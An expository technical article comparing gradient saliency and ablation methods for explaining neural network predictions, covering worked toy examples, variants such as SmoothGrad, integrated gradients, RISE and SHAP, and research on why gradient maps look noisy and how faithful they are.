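# Gradient saliency and ablation as explanations of neural networks: noise, cost and use in real time

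## What gradient saliency and ablation compute

Gradient saliency and ablation are two families of methods that estimate which parts of an input a neural network's output depended on. Gradient saliency takes the derivative of the output with respect to each input value. Ablation removes part of the input, runs the network again and records how much the output changed. Both produce a saliency map, which scores each part of the input (such as a pixel, a region of a photograph or a word) by its estimated importance to one output. Developers use these maps to look for faults in a model, and a doctor might see one next to a prediction about a scan. Gradient maps are usually quick to compute but often look speckled, while ablation maps usually look smoother but require many runs of the network.

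### A network as a function

This section treats a network as a function f that takes a list of numbers x = (x₁, ..., x_d) and returns one or more numbers. An image classifier takes the red, green and blue brightness of every pixel, so a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels supplies 150,528 inputs. In the convolutional networks that Zeiler and Fergus (2013) examined in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, each layer slides a set of learned filters over the output of the layer before it, then applies the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(z, 0), which sets every negative result to zero. Some layers then keep only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. The last layers combine what remains into one score per class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

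A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output. In a backward pass, the backpropagation algorithm starts at a chosen output and applies the chain rule of calculus layer by layer towards the input. At a ReLU, the derivative passes through unchanged if the ReLU received a positive number on the forward pass, and becomes zero if it received a negative one. In training, developers use backpropagation to work out how to adjust the network's weights. For an explanation, the weights stay fixed and the calculation continues to the input, where it gives the derivative for all 150,528 values at once.

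A saliency map is computed for one output, so the same image has a different map for each class. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, describe a photograph of several sheep in which a standard classifier also detects a cow. Their maps show that the network recognised only the white sheep as sheep and mistook the black one for a cow.

### Gradient saliency

Gradient saliency is usually defined as in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013). The saliency of input i is |∂f/∂xᵢ|, the absolute value of the derivative of the class score f with respect to that input. The paper uses the class score before the softmax, because a class's probability can also rise just because the scores of other classes fall. A colour pixel has three derivatives, one per channel, and the paper keeps the largest absolute value.

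Simonyan and colleagues start from a linear model, f(x) = w₁x₁ + ... + w_d x_d + b, where the size of each weight shows how much the corresponding pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but near a given image a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it by a linear function whose weights are the derivatives at that image. The saliency map shows the weights of this local approximation. Simonyan and colleagues also interpret the pixels with large derivatives as those that need to change least to move the score most.

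Taking the absolute value discards the sign, and researchers disagree about whether that is a loss. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, found that it gave clearer pictures on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They suggest that the sign there depends on context, since a dark ball on a bright background has a negative gradient and a white ball on a dark background has a positive one. In the standard dataset of handwritten digits, the digits are always white, so a positive gradient does indicate evidence for the class. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, left the absolute version out of their comparison because it cannot separate evidence for a class from evidence against it.

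### Ablation

The ablation score of a part is f(x) minus f(x with that part replaced). A positive score means that replacing the part lowered the output. Pixels have to be replaced rather than deleted because most networks accept only inputs of a fixed size. The replacement, such as black, grey, blur or noise, is called the fill value.

Zeiler and Fergus introduced the best-known version for images, called occlusion. The form common today works as follows.

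1. Run the network on the intact image and note the score of the class in question.
2. Cover the top left corner with a grey square and run the network again.
3. Subtract the new score from the original one and store the difference at that position.
4. Move the square by a fixed step, from left to right and from top to bottom, and repeat until it has visited the whole image.
5. Colour the stored differences as a heat map.

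Their figures plot the probability of the correct class at each position of the square. One uses a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball. When the square covers the dog's face, the probability of "pomeranian" drops sharply, and if the ball is still visible, the network's answer becomes "tennis ball". In another, the strongest response in a late layer comes from lettering on a car, but covering the wheel changes the classifier's output most.

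Users of this procedure have to choose the size of the square, the fill value and how to measure the change in score. An appendix to *Grad-CAM* (2016) compares squares from 10 × 10 to 90 × 90 pixels and settles on 35 × 35 as a compromise between a sharp map and a smooth one. Ancona and colleagues also saw the map change with the size of the square, and in their example it concentrated on the main subject only when the squares were large. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes a variant that fills each patch with random pixel values instead of grey. Any fill can also introduce evidence that was not in the original image. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that an oval piece of image on a plain canvas may look like a balloon to a classifier. The algorithm in *Occlusion Sensitivity Analysis with Augmentation Subspace Perturbation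 in Deep Feature Space* (2023) replaces the subtraction with the relative drop, one minus the ratio of the new score to the old, and adds it to every pixel that the mask hid.

### The same function through both methods

A function of two inputs is enough to make the methods contradict each other. Take

f(x₁, x₂) = min(x₁, 1) + 0.1 sin(100 x₂)

at the point x₁ = 2, x₂ = 0.5, where f is about 0.97. The first term rises with x₁ until x₁ reaches 1 and stays flat from there on. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use this term by itself as an example, in the form 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁), which makes it a very small neural network. The second term is a ripple, low but extremely steep.

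At x₁ = 2, the ReLU's input is −1, where its slope is 0, so the derivative with respect to x₁ is 0. The derivative with respect to x₂ is 10 cos(100 x₂), which is about 9.65 at x₂ = 0.5. Gradient saliency therefore assigns all the importance to x₂.

Ablation with 0 as the fill value reverses the ranking given by gradient saliency. Replacing x₁ by 0 takes the first term from 1 to 0, so the score of x₁ is 1, which is more than the whole output. Replacing x₂ by 0 takes the second term from about −0.03 to 0, so the score of x₂ is about −0.03.

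Both calculations are correct. The derivative measures sensitivity, which is how fast the output responds to a tiny change in an input, while ablation measures the effect of removing the input. Ancona and colleagues give an exact relation between them: the effect of setting xᵢ to 0 equals xᵢ times the average derivative as xᵢ alone moves from 0 to its actual value. For x₁, the slope is 1 over the first half of that range and 0 over the second half, so the average is 0.5 and the removal effect is 0.5 × 2 = 1, although the gradient at the actual value is 0. For x₂, the slope swings between +10 and −10 through almost eight full cycles. These swings nearly cancel, so removing x₂ has little effect, but the gradient measures the slope at only one point in the oscillation.

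Whether the derivative or the removal effect is more useful depends on the question. Ancona and colleagues illustrate this with a linear model of capital in ten years' time, C = 1.05 x₁ + 10 x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are two investments. The derivatives, 1.05 and 10, are useful for deciding where to put the next euro. If the investor holds 10,000 in the first investment and 100 in the second, the removal effects are 10,500 and 1,000, which are the amounts each investment contributes to the final capital. Someone who asks why a network gave a particular output for a particular input usually wants to know what each input contributed. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) calls plain gradients unsuitable for that purpose. In its regression example, an input with a linear effect received a gradient score of about one regardless of its value, and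 therefore regardless of its contribution to the prediction.

Ablation has its own weakness here, because its scores depend on the fill value. Replacing x₁ with 1 instead of 0 leaves the first term unchanged, so the removal effect of x₁ is zero. The score of x₂ varies less, staying between −0.13 and 0.07 for any fill value.

### Inputs that can stand in for each other

Gradient saliency and one-at-a-time ablation can also both assign zero importance to inputs that together determine the output. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses a small network that computes g(x₁, x₂) = min(1, x₁ + x₂). At the point (1, 1), the sum is 2, so a small change to either input leaves the output at 1, and both derivatives are zero. Setting either input to 0 reduces the sum to 1 and leaves the output unchanged, but setting both to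 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0.

If a classifier needed to see only one of a car's two visible wheels, covering either wheel alone would leave its score unchanged, but a square large enough to cover both would lower it. The size of the square can therefore change the map. Shrikumar and colleagues attribute this failure to detect inputs that matter to saturation. The inputs have already contributed all they can, so varying them one at a time, by a little or a lot, doesn't change the output.

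### The main variants

Most later methods fix one of these faults or reduce the computation needed. SmoothGrad adds random noise to many copies of the input and averages their gradient maps. Smilkov and colleagues, who introduced it, recommend noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values, and saw little visible change beyond about 50 copies.

Integrated gradients, from Sundararajan and colleagues, needs a reference input such as a black image. The method averages the gradients along the straight line from the reference to the real input and multiplies the average by the difference between the two inputs. The scores then add up to the difference between the network's outputs for those inputs, a property called completeness. The method computes only gradients, but like ablation it compares the input with a reference. It changes all parts of the input together, whereas ablation changes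 one part and keeps the rest fixed.

A late convolutional layer outputs many coarse grids, each the response to a learned feature. A class activation map is a sum of these grids, with weights that depend on the class, stretched to the size of the image. Grad-CAM weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that grid. HiResCAM skips the averaging and multiplies each grid by its gradient position by position.

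RISE, by Petsiuk and colleagues, ablates images with random masks. Each mask dims about half of the image in soft-edged patches. A pixel's score is the average class score over the masked images, weighted by how visible the pixel was in each.

LIME also hides random combinations of regions, but then fits a linear model to the network's outputs, giving more weight to the versions closest to the original, and uses the model's coefficients as the scores. SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory. A part's score is the average change in the output when that part is added to those already present, across every order in which the parts could be added. KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP, fits the same kind of linear model as LIME, with weights chosen so that the coefficients approximate Shapley values.

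*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) places occlusion, RISE, LIME and SHAP in a family of 26 methods that differ in how they remove a part, which behaviour of the model they measure, and how they combine many measurements into one score. The paper traces the idea of removal to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which identifies a cause by comparing a case where it is present with an otherwise identical case where it is absent. Gradients fit this framework only as the limit of an infinitely small change, which doesn't remove anything.

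The two example functions show which problems the variants fix. In these examples, SmoothGrad uses noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the other methods use 0 as the fill value or reference, and RISE keeps each input half the time.

| Method | x₁ in f | x₂ in f | x₁ in g | x₂ in g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 0 | 9.65 | 0 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ablation, one input at a time | 1 | −0.03 | 0 | 0 |
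| Integrated gradients | 1 | −0.03 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| SHAP | 1 | −0.03 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| RISE | 0.99 | 0.47 | 1 | 1 |

SmoothGrad smooths out the ripple in x₂ but leaves the score for x₁ unchanged, because no realistic amount of noise would move x₁ from 2 to below 1. The score for x₂ is zero because the formula of Smilkov and colleagues averages signed gradients. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, define SmoothGrad as an average of absolute values, which leaves x₂ with a score of about 6.4. Integrated gradients and SHAP recover the inputs of g that the simpler methods missed, and split the credit evenly. An input with no influence would get a RISE score of 0.49 in f and 0.75 in g, so only the comparison between inputs is informative.

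The credit that integrated gradients assigns to each input depends on the choice of reference. Sarpong and Commey apply the method to the product x₁x₂ at (1, 1). With (0, 0) as the reference, each input gets half the credit, and with (1, 0), x₂ gets all of it. The network and the prediction are the same in both cases, and each answer is correct for its own comparison.

### Noise, faithfulness and time

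How noisy a map is, how faithful it is, and how long it takes to produce are separate properties that are easy to confuse.

Noise is rapid variation between neighbouring scores that a reader cannot connect to anything in the input. It describes how the map looks, and a noisy map may still be correct. Smilkov and colleagues note that the scattered bright pixels in raw gradient maps may be central to the network's decision, or may come from meaningless local fluctuations in the derivative. A reader cannot tell which by looking at the map. RISE maps, which don't use gradients, can also be noisy when they are made with too few random masks.

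Faithfulness is how well a map reflects what the model used. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. With images, a map can easily have one without the other. Petsiuk and colleagues imagine a classifier that recognises cars by the road beneath them. A faithful map would highlight the road and so look wrong to people, who would be misled by a more plausible map that outlined the car. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes reflects the model's reasoning. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in that case.

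Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement of an explanation's quality has no place in a test of faithfulness, because people who already knew how the model reasoned would not need the explanation. They also argue that an explanation can improve its users' performance without being faithful. They describe a fictional system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Its users would soon learn when to trust the model and would do better at their task, even though the highlighting contains nothing about how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg do not expect any method to be perfectly faithful, since an explanation simplifies and so loses information. They would rather measure degrees of faithfulness for particular models, tasks and kinds of input.

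Speed can be measured as latency or throughput. Latency is the time from receiving one input to having its explanation. Throughput is the number of explanations a system produces per unit of time when it processes many inputs together. A system that processes a thousand images in one batch can have high throughput even if each explanation takes too long to arrive.

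## Why gradient maps look noisy and ablation maps look smooth

Gradient maps look noisy partly because a network built from ReLU units is piecewise linear, so its gradient changes abruptly. Each ReLU unit either passes its input on or outputs zero. As long as no unit switches between the two, the network only multiplies by fixed weights and adds, so its output is a linear function of the input plus a constant. When a small change in the input switches a unit, a different linear function applies, and the gradient jumps even though the output stays continuous. Max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, causes the same kind of jump when a different value becomes the largest.

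The gradient can jump even in a network with one input and two units. An example is h(x) = ReLU(x) − 3 ReLU(x − 1), whose slope is 1 between 0 and 1 and −2 above 1. Moving x from 0.99 to 1.01 changes the output only from 0.99 to 0.98, but it changes the gradient from 1 to −2.

Smilkov and colleagues gradually blended a photograph into a copy with a little random noise added (a standard deviation of 0.01) and tested the images on a large image classifier. The original and the noisy copy looked identical to a person, and the network classified every image in between correctly. But the derivatives for the red, green and blue values of a single pixel changed considerably during the blend, even relative to the largest derivative in the map.

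In deeper networks, the gradient jumps more often as the input changes. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) built networks that take a single number as input, with 200 ReLU units in each layer, and computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the gradient resembled a random walk, so neighbouring inputs had similar gradients. With 24 layers, it resembled white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the next.

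They explain this by counting paths. The gradient is a sum over the active paths from input to output, meaning those on which every unit is on, and each path contributes the product of its weights. Suppose that, for any two inputs, half the units in a layer are on for each input and a quarter are on for both. Then half the units that are on for one input are also on for the other, so the two inputs share only 1/2^L of their active paths through L layers. The correlation between their gradients is also 1/2^L, about 0.001 for ten layers. In residual networks, which add each block's input to its output, the correlation falls much more slowly. With suitable rescaling and batch normalization (which standardises the values inside the network), it falls roughly as 1/√L.

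This result only partly explains noisy saliency maps. Balduzzi and colleagues were studying why deep networks are hard to train, and they analysed networks with random weights, before training. They expected the effect to weaken during training. They also compared the gradient at two different inputs, whereas the speckle in a saliency map is variation between neighbouring pixels of one input. Jumps between inputs make any single map somewhat arbitrary, but they don't explain why it looks speckled.

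### Max-pooling and striding

In *Saliency strikes back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) analyzed the speckle with a Fourier transform, which writes a map as a sum of waves. Low frequencies make up broad patches, and high frequencies make up changes from one pixel to the next. In spectra averaged over maps for 1,000 images, gradient methods had more power at high frequencies than ablation methods, and Grad-CAM lay in between. They reported the same pattern for two convolutional networks, ResNet50 and ConvNeXt, and for ViT, a transformer that processes an image as a sequence of patches.

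They traced most of the excess to the steps where a convolutional network shrinks its grid of values. Suppose max-pooling keeps the largest of four values, and a gradient of 4 arrives from the layers above. Only the largest value affected the output, so it receives the whole 4 and the other three receive 0. Average pooling would give each of the four a gradient of 1. Across the grid, max-pooling leaves a checkerboard-like pattern.

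Striding, in which a filter skips positions as it slides, can also leave a pattern in a gradient map. In one dimension, a filter three values wide that moves two places at a time covers every second value twice and the others once. The values covered twice have more routes to the output, so their gradients tend to differ from their neighbours'.

To test this account, Muzellec and colleagues followed the gradient backwards through ResNet50 and found that its high-frequency content rose sharply at the downsampling steps. An untrained ResNet50 showed a similar trend, so the cause lies in the architecture rather than in training. Switching to average pooling reduced the high frequencies, but some remained, possibly because of striding. VGG16, an older convolutional network, behaved similarly.

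Muzellec and colleagues tested whether the gradient's high frequencies carry useful information. The gradient can be used to predict the network's output after a small change ε to the input x, as f(x) + ε·∇f(x). They removed progressively more of the high frequencies, until only waves of up to 5 cycles per image remained, and measured how much worse this prediction became. The error stayed close to that of the unfiltered gradient. Replacing the gradient with zeros, random noise or a shuffled copy gave much larger errors, in some cases ten times the error of the most heavily filtered gradient. They concluded that the high frequencies are uninformative and can be treated as noise.

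### Noise as real sensitivity

*On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) argues nearly the opposite, that a grainy map reflects a network that relies on fine detail, sometimes on individual pixels. On this view, a method that smooths the map explains a substitute function instead of the network.

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many noisy copies of an image. This average equals the gradient of a blurred network, whose output is the average of the original network's outputs for those copies. With enough copies, a SmoothGrad map is an accurate gradient map of the blurred network, but the original network made the prediction.

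The argument depends on a link between high frequencies in a network, meaning that its output changes sharply as the pixel values change, and high frequencies in a map, meaning that its scores vary quickly from pixel to pixel. Mehrpanah and colleagues give a theorem that, for data such as photographs, where neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, more high frequencies in the network produce more in the map. Parts of their theory treat a network as a kernel method, an approximation derived for extremely wide networks, so they also tested the theory's predictions by experiment.

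They measure the graininess of a map by its expected frequency,

EF = ∫ ω S(ω) dω,

where S(ω) is the share of the map's power at spatial frequency ω. This is the average frequency in the map, weighted by power. Before computing it they convert the scores to ranks, so that the overall size of the gradients doesn't matter.

In their main experiment they trained convolutional networks that differed only in the smoothness of their activation function. They used softplus, (1/β) ln(1 + e^(βz)), which rounds off the corner of ReLU and approaches ReLU as β grows. They trained on small pictures of clothes, small colour photographs and two sizes of Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. For each dataset they trained from ten random starting points and stopped at a fixed accuracy, such as 60 per cent on Imagenette, to compare networks that performed about equally well. Expected frequency rose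 with β on every dataset, so sharper activation functions gave grainier gradient maps.

Their "explanation gap" measures how far a method departs from the original network. Its exact form is the squared difference between the network's gradients and the substitute function's, summed over the data. The substitute is usually implicit, so in practice they use the absolute difference in expected frequency between the plain gradient map and the method's map. The table gives their results for networks trained on Imagenette, with values multiplied by 10,000.

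| Map | EF, ReLU | Gap, ReLU | EF, softplus (β = 0.9) | Gap, softplus (β = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.390 | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.104 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.396 | 0.007 | 0.205 | 0.003 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.293 | 0.097 | 0.177 | 0.025 |

The softplus network had a smoother gradient map before any treatment than the ReLU network had after SmoothGrad. This supports the paper's practical suggestion to train a smoother network instead of smoothing the explanations of a rough one. However, doing so may reduce accuracy. When Mehrpanah and colleagues removed the limit on accuracy and trained for about 200 epochs, the smoother networks were less accurate. They interpret this as a result of restricting access to fine detail, but also note that the usual ways of setting initial weights suit ReLU better than softplus.

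Batch normalization increased the high frequencies considerably. Depth had little effect in these trained networks, unlike in the untrained networks studied by Balduzzi and colleagues. The theory was less accurate for vision transformers. A version with ReLU had a slightly lower expected frequency than one with GELU, a smoother activation function, although the theory predicts the reverse.

A small explanation gap does not guarantee that a map is faithful. The plain gradient has a gap of zero by definition, even where it misses an input that contributes most of the output, as with x₁ in the example function f from the previous section. The practical version of the measure also compares only one average per map. Integrated gradients has a gap close to zero in the table, but it reverses the plain gradient's ranking in f.

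### What would separate the two readings

Both groups agree that the gradient contains high frequencies and that the architecture affects them. They disagree about whether removing them discards information about the network. Tracing the high frequencies to max-pooling doesn't settle this, because max-pooling is part of the network. The gradient is the exact derivative, so its checkerboard pattern correctly predicts how the output responds to a small enough change in the input. The high frequencies can be meaningless only if that prediction fails for changes of a realistic size, or if real images never vary in that pattern.

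The result of Muzellec and colleagues' first-order test depends on which steps ε are tried. The predicted change ε·∇f(x) can be calculated by multiplying each wave in the step by the matching wave in the gradient and adding up the products. If a step consists mostly of broad changes in brightness, its high-frequency waves are close to zero, so removing the gradient's high frequencies barely changes the prediction. Low error for such steps therefore doesn't rule out that the network relies strongly on fine detail.

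A more decisive experiment would add fine patterns to an image at increasing strength and compare the change in the output with the changes predicted from the raw and filtered gradients. If the raw gradient's predictions stayed accurate up to the strength of fine detail in ordinary photographs, filtering would remove real information about how the network responds to that detail. Filtering would lose only information about tiny changes to the image if those predictions failed for all but the faintest patterns. The result could differ between networks.

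An earlier experiment provides some evidence that gradients can highlight useless pixels. In *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) replaced the top left corner of every training image in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with a 10 × 10 patch of random values. The patch contained no information about the class, and the network's final accuracy hardly changed, but gradient maps were still clearly nonzero in that corner. Kim and colleagues concluded that saliency maps can be untruthful, but added that irrelevant features may not cause all of the noise.

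Their result does not rule out the view of Mehrpanah and colleagues. A network can respond to a patch that is useless for the task, because training may never have removed that response. In that case the map accurately shows a flaw in the network. An ablation test, which fills the patch with fresh random values and records how much the class score changes, would show whether the network responds to the patch.

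In a related test, Kim and colleagues gradually removed the internal activations that corresponded to either the object or the background in 100 images. Removing object activations reduced the network's preference for the correct class more than removing background activations did, although both kinds seemed to pass through the layers about equally often. They suggest that irrelevant features pass through the ReLUs, which gives them nonzero gradients. Their remedy, RectGrad, changes the backward pass so that a gradient continues through a unit only if the unit's activation multiplied by that gradient exceeds a threshold.

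### Maps that change with the training run

Noise can also mean that two equally good networks have different maps for the same image. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, trained 30 copies of ResNet18 on Imagenette from different random starting weights. All reached between 87.4 and 89.1 per cent accuracy. For each image, they divided the overall size of the average map by the overall size of the standard deviation between maps. This signal-to-noise ratio averaged 0.59 for plain gradients, so the variation between the networks' maps was about 70 per cent larger than what the maps had in common.

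Methods with smoother maps did not always agree better. In the same setting, the ratio was 2.36 for Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layers, 1.00 for LIME, 0.68 for SmoothGrad applied to integrated gradients and 0.39 for SHAP, which was worse than the plain gradient. A map can therefore look clean and still depend heavily on the random numbers used in training.

In a separate experiment with small networks, wider layers raised the ratio and extra layers lowered it, but nonlinear operations had the largest effect. Both ReLU and max-pooling reduced the ratio considerably. In VGG19, however, replacing ReLU with a smooth activation function barely changed the results. Smooth activation functions made single maps less grainy in the experiments of Mehrpanah and colleagues, but they apparently do not make the maps of different networks agree.

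Averaging the maps of 30 networks should raise the ratio about 5.5 times, since random variation shrinks with the square root of the number averaged. Woerl and colleagues recommend this for scientists who use networks to learn about the data, for example to find which features of a tissue sample predict the course of a disease. Averaging is less suitable for explaining why one particular network made a decision. Videos of the maps suggested that the networks partly focused on different features of the same object. If so, each map may be right about its own network, and the average would hide real differences between them.

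### SmoothGrad as a filter

Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, describe SmoothGrad, the average gradient over noisy copies of the input, as two filters with opposite effects. If part of the function is the wave a sin(kx), its derivative is ak cos(kx), so differentiating multiplies the wave's amplitude by its frequency k, which amplifies fast ripples. Averaging over Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ multiplies the amplitude by exp(−σ²k²/2), which suppresses them. The combined factor, k exp(−σ²k²/2), is largest at k = 1/σ, so SmoothGrad mostly shows features of the function around that frequency, and doubling σ halves the frequency. Mehrpanah et al. show ResNet50 maps of the same image that change markedly with the noise level, and they warn against choosing the level whose map looks most reasonable.

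The ripple 0.1 sin(100 x₂) in the example function has k = 100, so with σ = 0.1 the exponent is −0.1² × 100² / 2 = −50. The ripple's expected gradient shrinks to exp(−50), or about 2 × 10⁻²², of its original size. The score for x₁ is still zero, because the slope begins ten standard deviations away.

These are expected values, and a real calculation uses a limited number of copies. In this example, noise of 0.1 shifts the phase of the ripple so much that each copy's gradient for x₂ is close to a random draw, with a standard deviation of about 7. Averaging 50 copies reduces the standard deviation to about 1. Reducing it to 0.01 would take around 500,000 copies, each with its own backward pass. Fifty copies looked sufficient to Smilkov and colleagues, but they were judging the appearance of a photograph's map, which is a less demanding standard.

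SmoothGrad can also introduce noise. Adding random values to an image can push a pixel outside the range of brightness an image can have, where the network's behaviour has no bearing on real images. *AdaptGrad* (2024) puts the proportion of noise from such samples at up to 12.6 per cent and argues that this noise affects almost every SmoothGrad map.

Researchers also disagree about why SmoothGrad helps. In *NoiseGrad*, Bykov, Hedström and colleagues (2022) point out that the recommended noise level of 10 to 20 per cent is large enough to change the predicted class of some noisy copies, and that accuracy falls significantly. They suggest that, besides averaging out small jumps, SmoothGrad collects gradients from near the boundary between classes, where the output is steepest. If they are right, the map partly describes how the network separates classes some distance from the image.

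Their own method, NoiseGrad, leaves the image unchanged, multiplies the network's weights by random factors close to 1, and averages the gradient maps of the altered networks. As a rule of thumb, they choose the amount of noise that reduces the network's accuracy above chance by about 5 per cent. In their test on handwritten digits pasted onto photographs, the sensitivity of the maps to small changes in the input was 0.076 for the plain gradient, 0.059 for SmoothGrad and 0.022 for NoiseGrad. By the argument of Mehrpanah and colleagues, however, NoiseGrad also explains a substitute for the original network, since it averages over altered networks that nobody uses.

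### Filtering the map directly

FORGrad, the method of Muzellec and colleagues, takes the Fourier transform of the computed gradient across the image, removes the frequencies above a cut-off and transforms the result back. Because this needs no extra runs of the network, it takes only slightly longer than computing a plain gradient map.

The cut-off is difficult to choose. For each combination of network and explanation method, Muzellec and colleagues tried a range of values on 1,280 images and kept the one with the best average faithfulness score. In one example with ResNet50, the best cut-off was 10 cycles per image, out of a possible 224, and at 5 the map became too blurred to interpret. Filtering raised the scores of most gradient methods on ResNet50. It helped ViT less, which Muzellec and colleagues attribute to ViT's smoother gradients and its lack of max-pooling and striding.

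SmoothGrad averages the score of one pixel over many slightly different images, while FORGrad averages neighbouring scores within one image. If x₁ and x₂ in the example function were neighbouring pixels, a strong enough filter would replace their gradients of 0 and 9.65 with about 4.8 each. The map would be smooth, but x₁'s score would come entirely from the ripple in x₂. Filtering works best where neighbouring pixels play similar roles, which they often do inside an object but less often at its edges.

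### Averaging along a path

Integrated gradients averages over a longer distance than SmoothGrad, so it recovers the contribution of x₁ that SmoothGrad misses. It also damps ripples, but less strongly than averaging over Gaussian noise does, because the average of a wave along a line shrinks only in inverse proportion to the wave's frequency. Parts of the path where the output barely changes can still add irregular gradients to the map.

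*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) introduces entropy-regularized integrated gradients, a method that treats those parts of the path differently.

1. Divide the straight line from a black image to the real image into steps (200 in the paper's experiments).
2. At each step, compute the gradient gᵢ for every input and the change in the network's output since the previous step.
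3. Give each input the weight exp(gᵢ²/τ), divided by the sum of these values over all inputs, so that the weights add up to 1.
4. Share out the change in the output according to the weights, and add up each input's shares over the whole path.

A step that leaves the output unchanged contributes nothing, whatever its gradients are. The formula for the weights follows the standard maximum-entropy principle, keeping them as even as possible while still favouring inputs with large squared gradients. A small temperature τ gives nearly all the credit to the few inputs with the largest gradients, and a large τ spreads it almost evenly.

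Myana and colleagues prove that the effect of unstable weights on the map has an upper bound proportional to 1/τ. The proof assumes a gradient without jumps, so it does not apply directly to a ReLU network. In experiments on convolutional and transformer networks, their maps were on average about 47 times as stable under small input changes as those of the next-best method, but scored only slightly higher on fidelity tests. A map that gave every pixel the same score would barely change but would be useless, so the temperature has to be low enough to keep the map informative. Myana and colleagues chose τ = 3 by trial.

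This method works poorly on the example function. The output rises because x₁ goes from 0 to 1, but the ripple makes the gradient for x₂ larger at nearly every step. With τ = 3 and a reference of (0, 0), the method assigns less than 0.1 to x₁ and about 0.9 to x₂, whereas integrated gradients assigns nearly everything to x₁. A higher temperature would at best split the credit evenly. The example is extreme, but it shows that weighting by squared gradients can bring back the problem that the path was meant to solve.

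### Why ablation maps are smoother

Ablation maps look smooth partly because of how the scores are laid out. Covering a square of the image produces one score, which applies to every pixel in the square. Neighbouring squares also overlap. A 35 × 35 pixel square that moves one pixel to the right still covers 34 of the same 35 columns, so the next score is usually similar. When the square moves in larger steps, software typically interpolates the scores in between, which smooths the map further.

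Covering many pixels at once also averages out some of the noise. For a small change, the drop in the output is roughly the sum of the gradients in the square, each multiplied by the change in its pixel. If the irregular parts of the 1,225 gradients were independent, they would largely cancel in the sum, becoming about 35 times weaker relative to the part the gradients share. Blurring a gradient map over the same square would have a similar effect. A fair comparison of noise should therefore use maps of the same resolution, since an ablation map with large squares cannot show fine detail even if the network depends on it.

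The size of the change also matters. A ripple a sin(kx) has a maximum slope of ak, which grows without limit as k increases. Removing the input, however, changes the ripple's contribution by at most 2a for any k. This is why the steep ripple in the example function barely affected its ablation scores.

In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) found that plain gradient maps were generally poor explanations of networks that play Atari video games from the images on the screen. They argue that a gradient compares every possible small change to the image, including combinations of pixel changes that have no visual meaning and would never occur in the game, whereas ablation tests one change that a person has chosen.

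Their change is a local blur. For an image I, a blurred copy A and a soft round mask M centred on one position, the altered image is

I′ = I(1 − M) + AM.

The mask is close to 1 at its centre and fades to 0, so the image changes only around that position. In Pong, blurring the position that contains the ball makes the ball's location less certain. The score is half the squared difference between the network's outputs, before the softmax, for the original image I and the blurred image I′. To save time, the score was computed only at every fifth pixel across and down, which gives 256 positions on an 80 × 80 frame, and the resulting map was enlarged to full size.

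The difference between the two outputs is approximately the distance from I to I′ times the derivative in that direction. Ablation can therefore be seen as a gradient measured over a finite distance in a chosen direction. Greydanus and colleagues hypothesize that their maps are easier to interpret because they restrict the change to a meaningful direction. But their method differs from a plain gradient in the size of the region, the size of the change and its direction at once, so the better maps can't be credited to any one of these differences.

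### When SmoothGrad and LIME agree

If ablation is a gradient measured over a distance, a gradient method and an ablation method that examine the same neighbourhood might give the same map. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues prove this for SmoothGrad and a variant of LIME called C-LIME (the "C" stands for "continuous") in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021).

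Instead of hiding regions, C-LIME adds Gaussian noise to the input many times. It then fits a linear model to the network's outputs, as LIME does, by ordinary least squares. It uses only forward passes. For noise with the same standard deviation σ in every input, the expected score of input i under both methods is

cov(aᵢ, f(a)) / σ²,

where a is the noisy input and the covariance measures how the i-th value and the output vary together. For C-LIME, this is the usual formula for the slope of a fitted line. For SmoothGrad, it follows from Stein's lemma, a result in statistics which says that the average slope of a function under Gaussian noise equals the same ratio.

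The equality holds only if the inputs are continuous, both methods use the same Gaussian noise centred on the input, and there are enough samples for the averages to settle. C-LIME also leaves out ordinary LIME's extra weight for samples near the original and its preference for models with few nonzero coefficients. The theorem therefore doesn't cover occlusion with a grey square or the usual version of LIME for images, which switches whole regions on and off.

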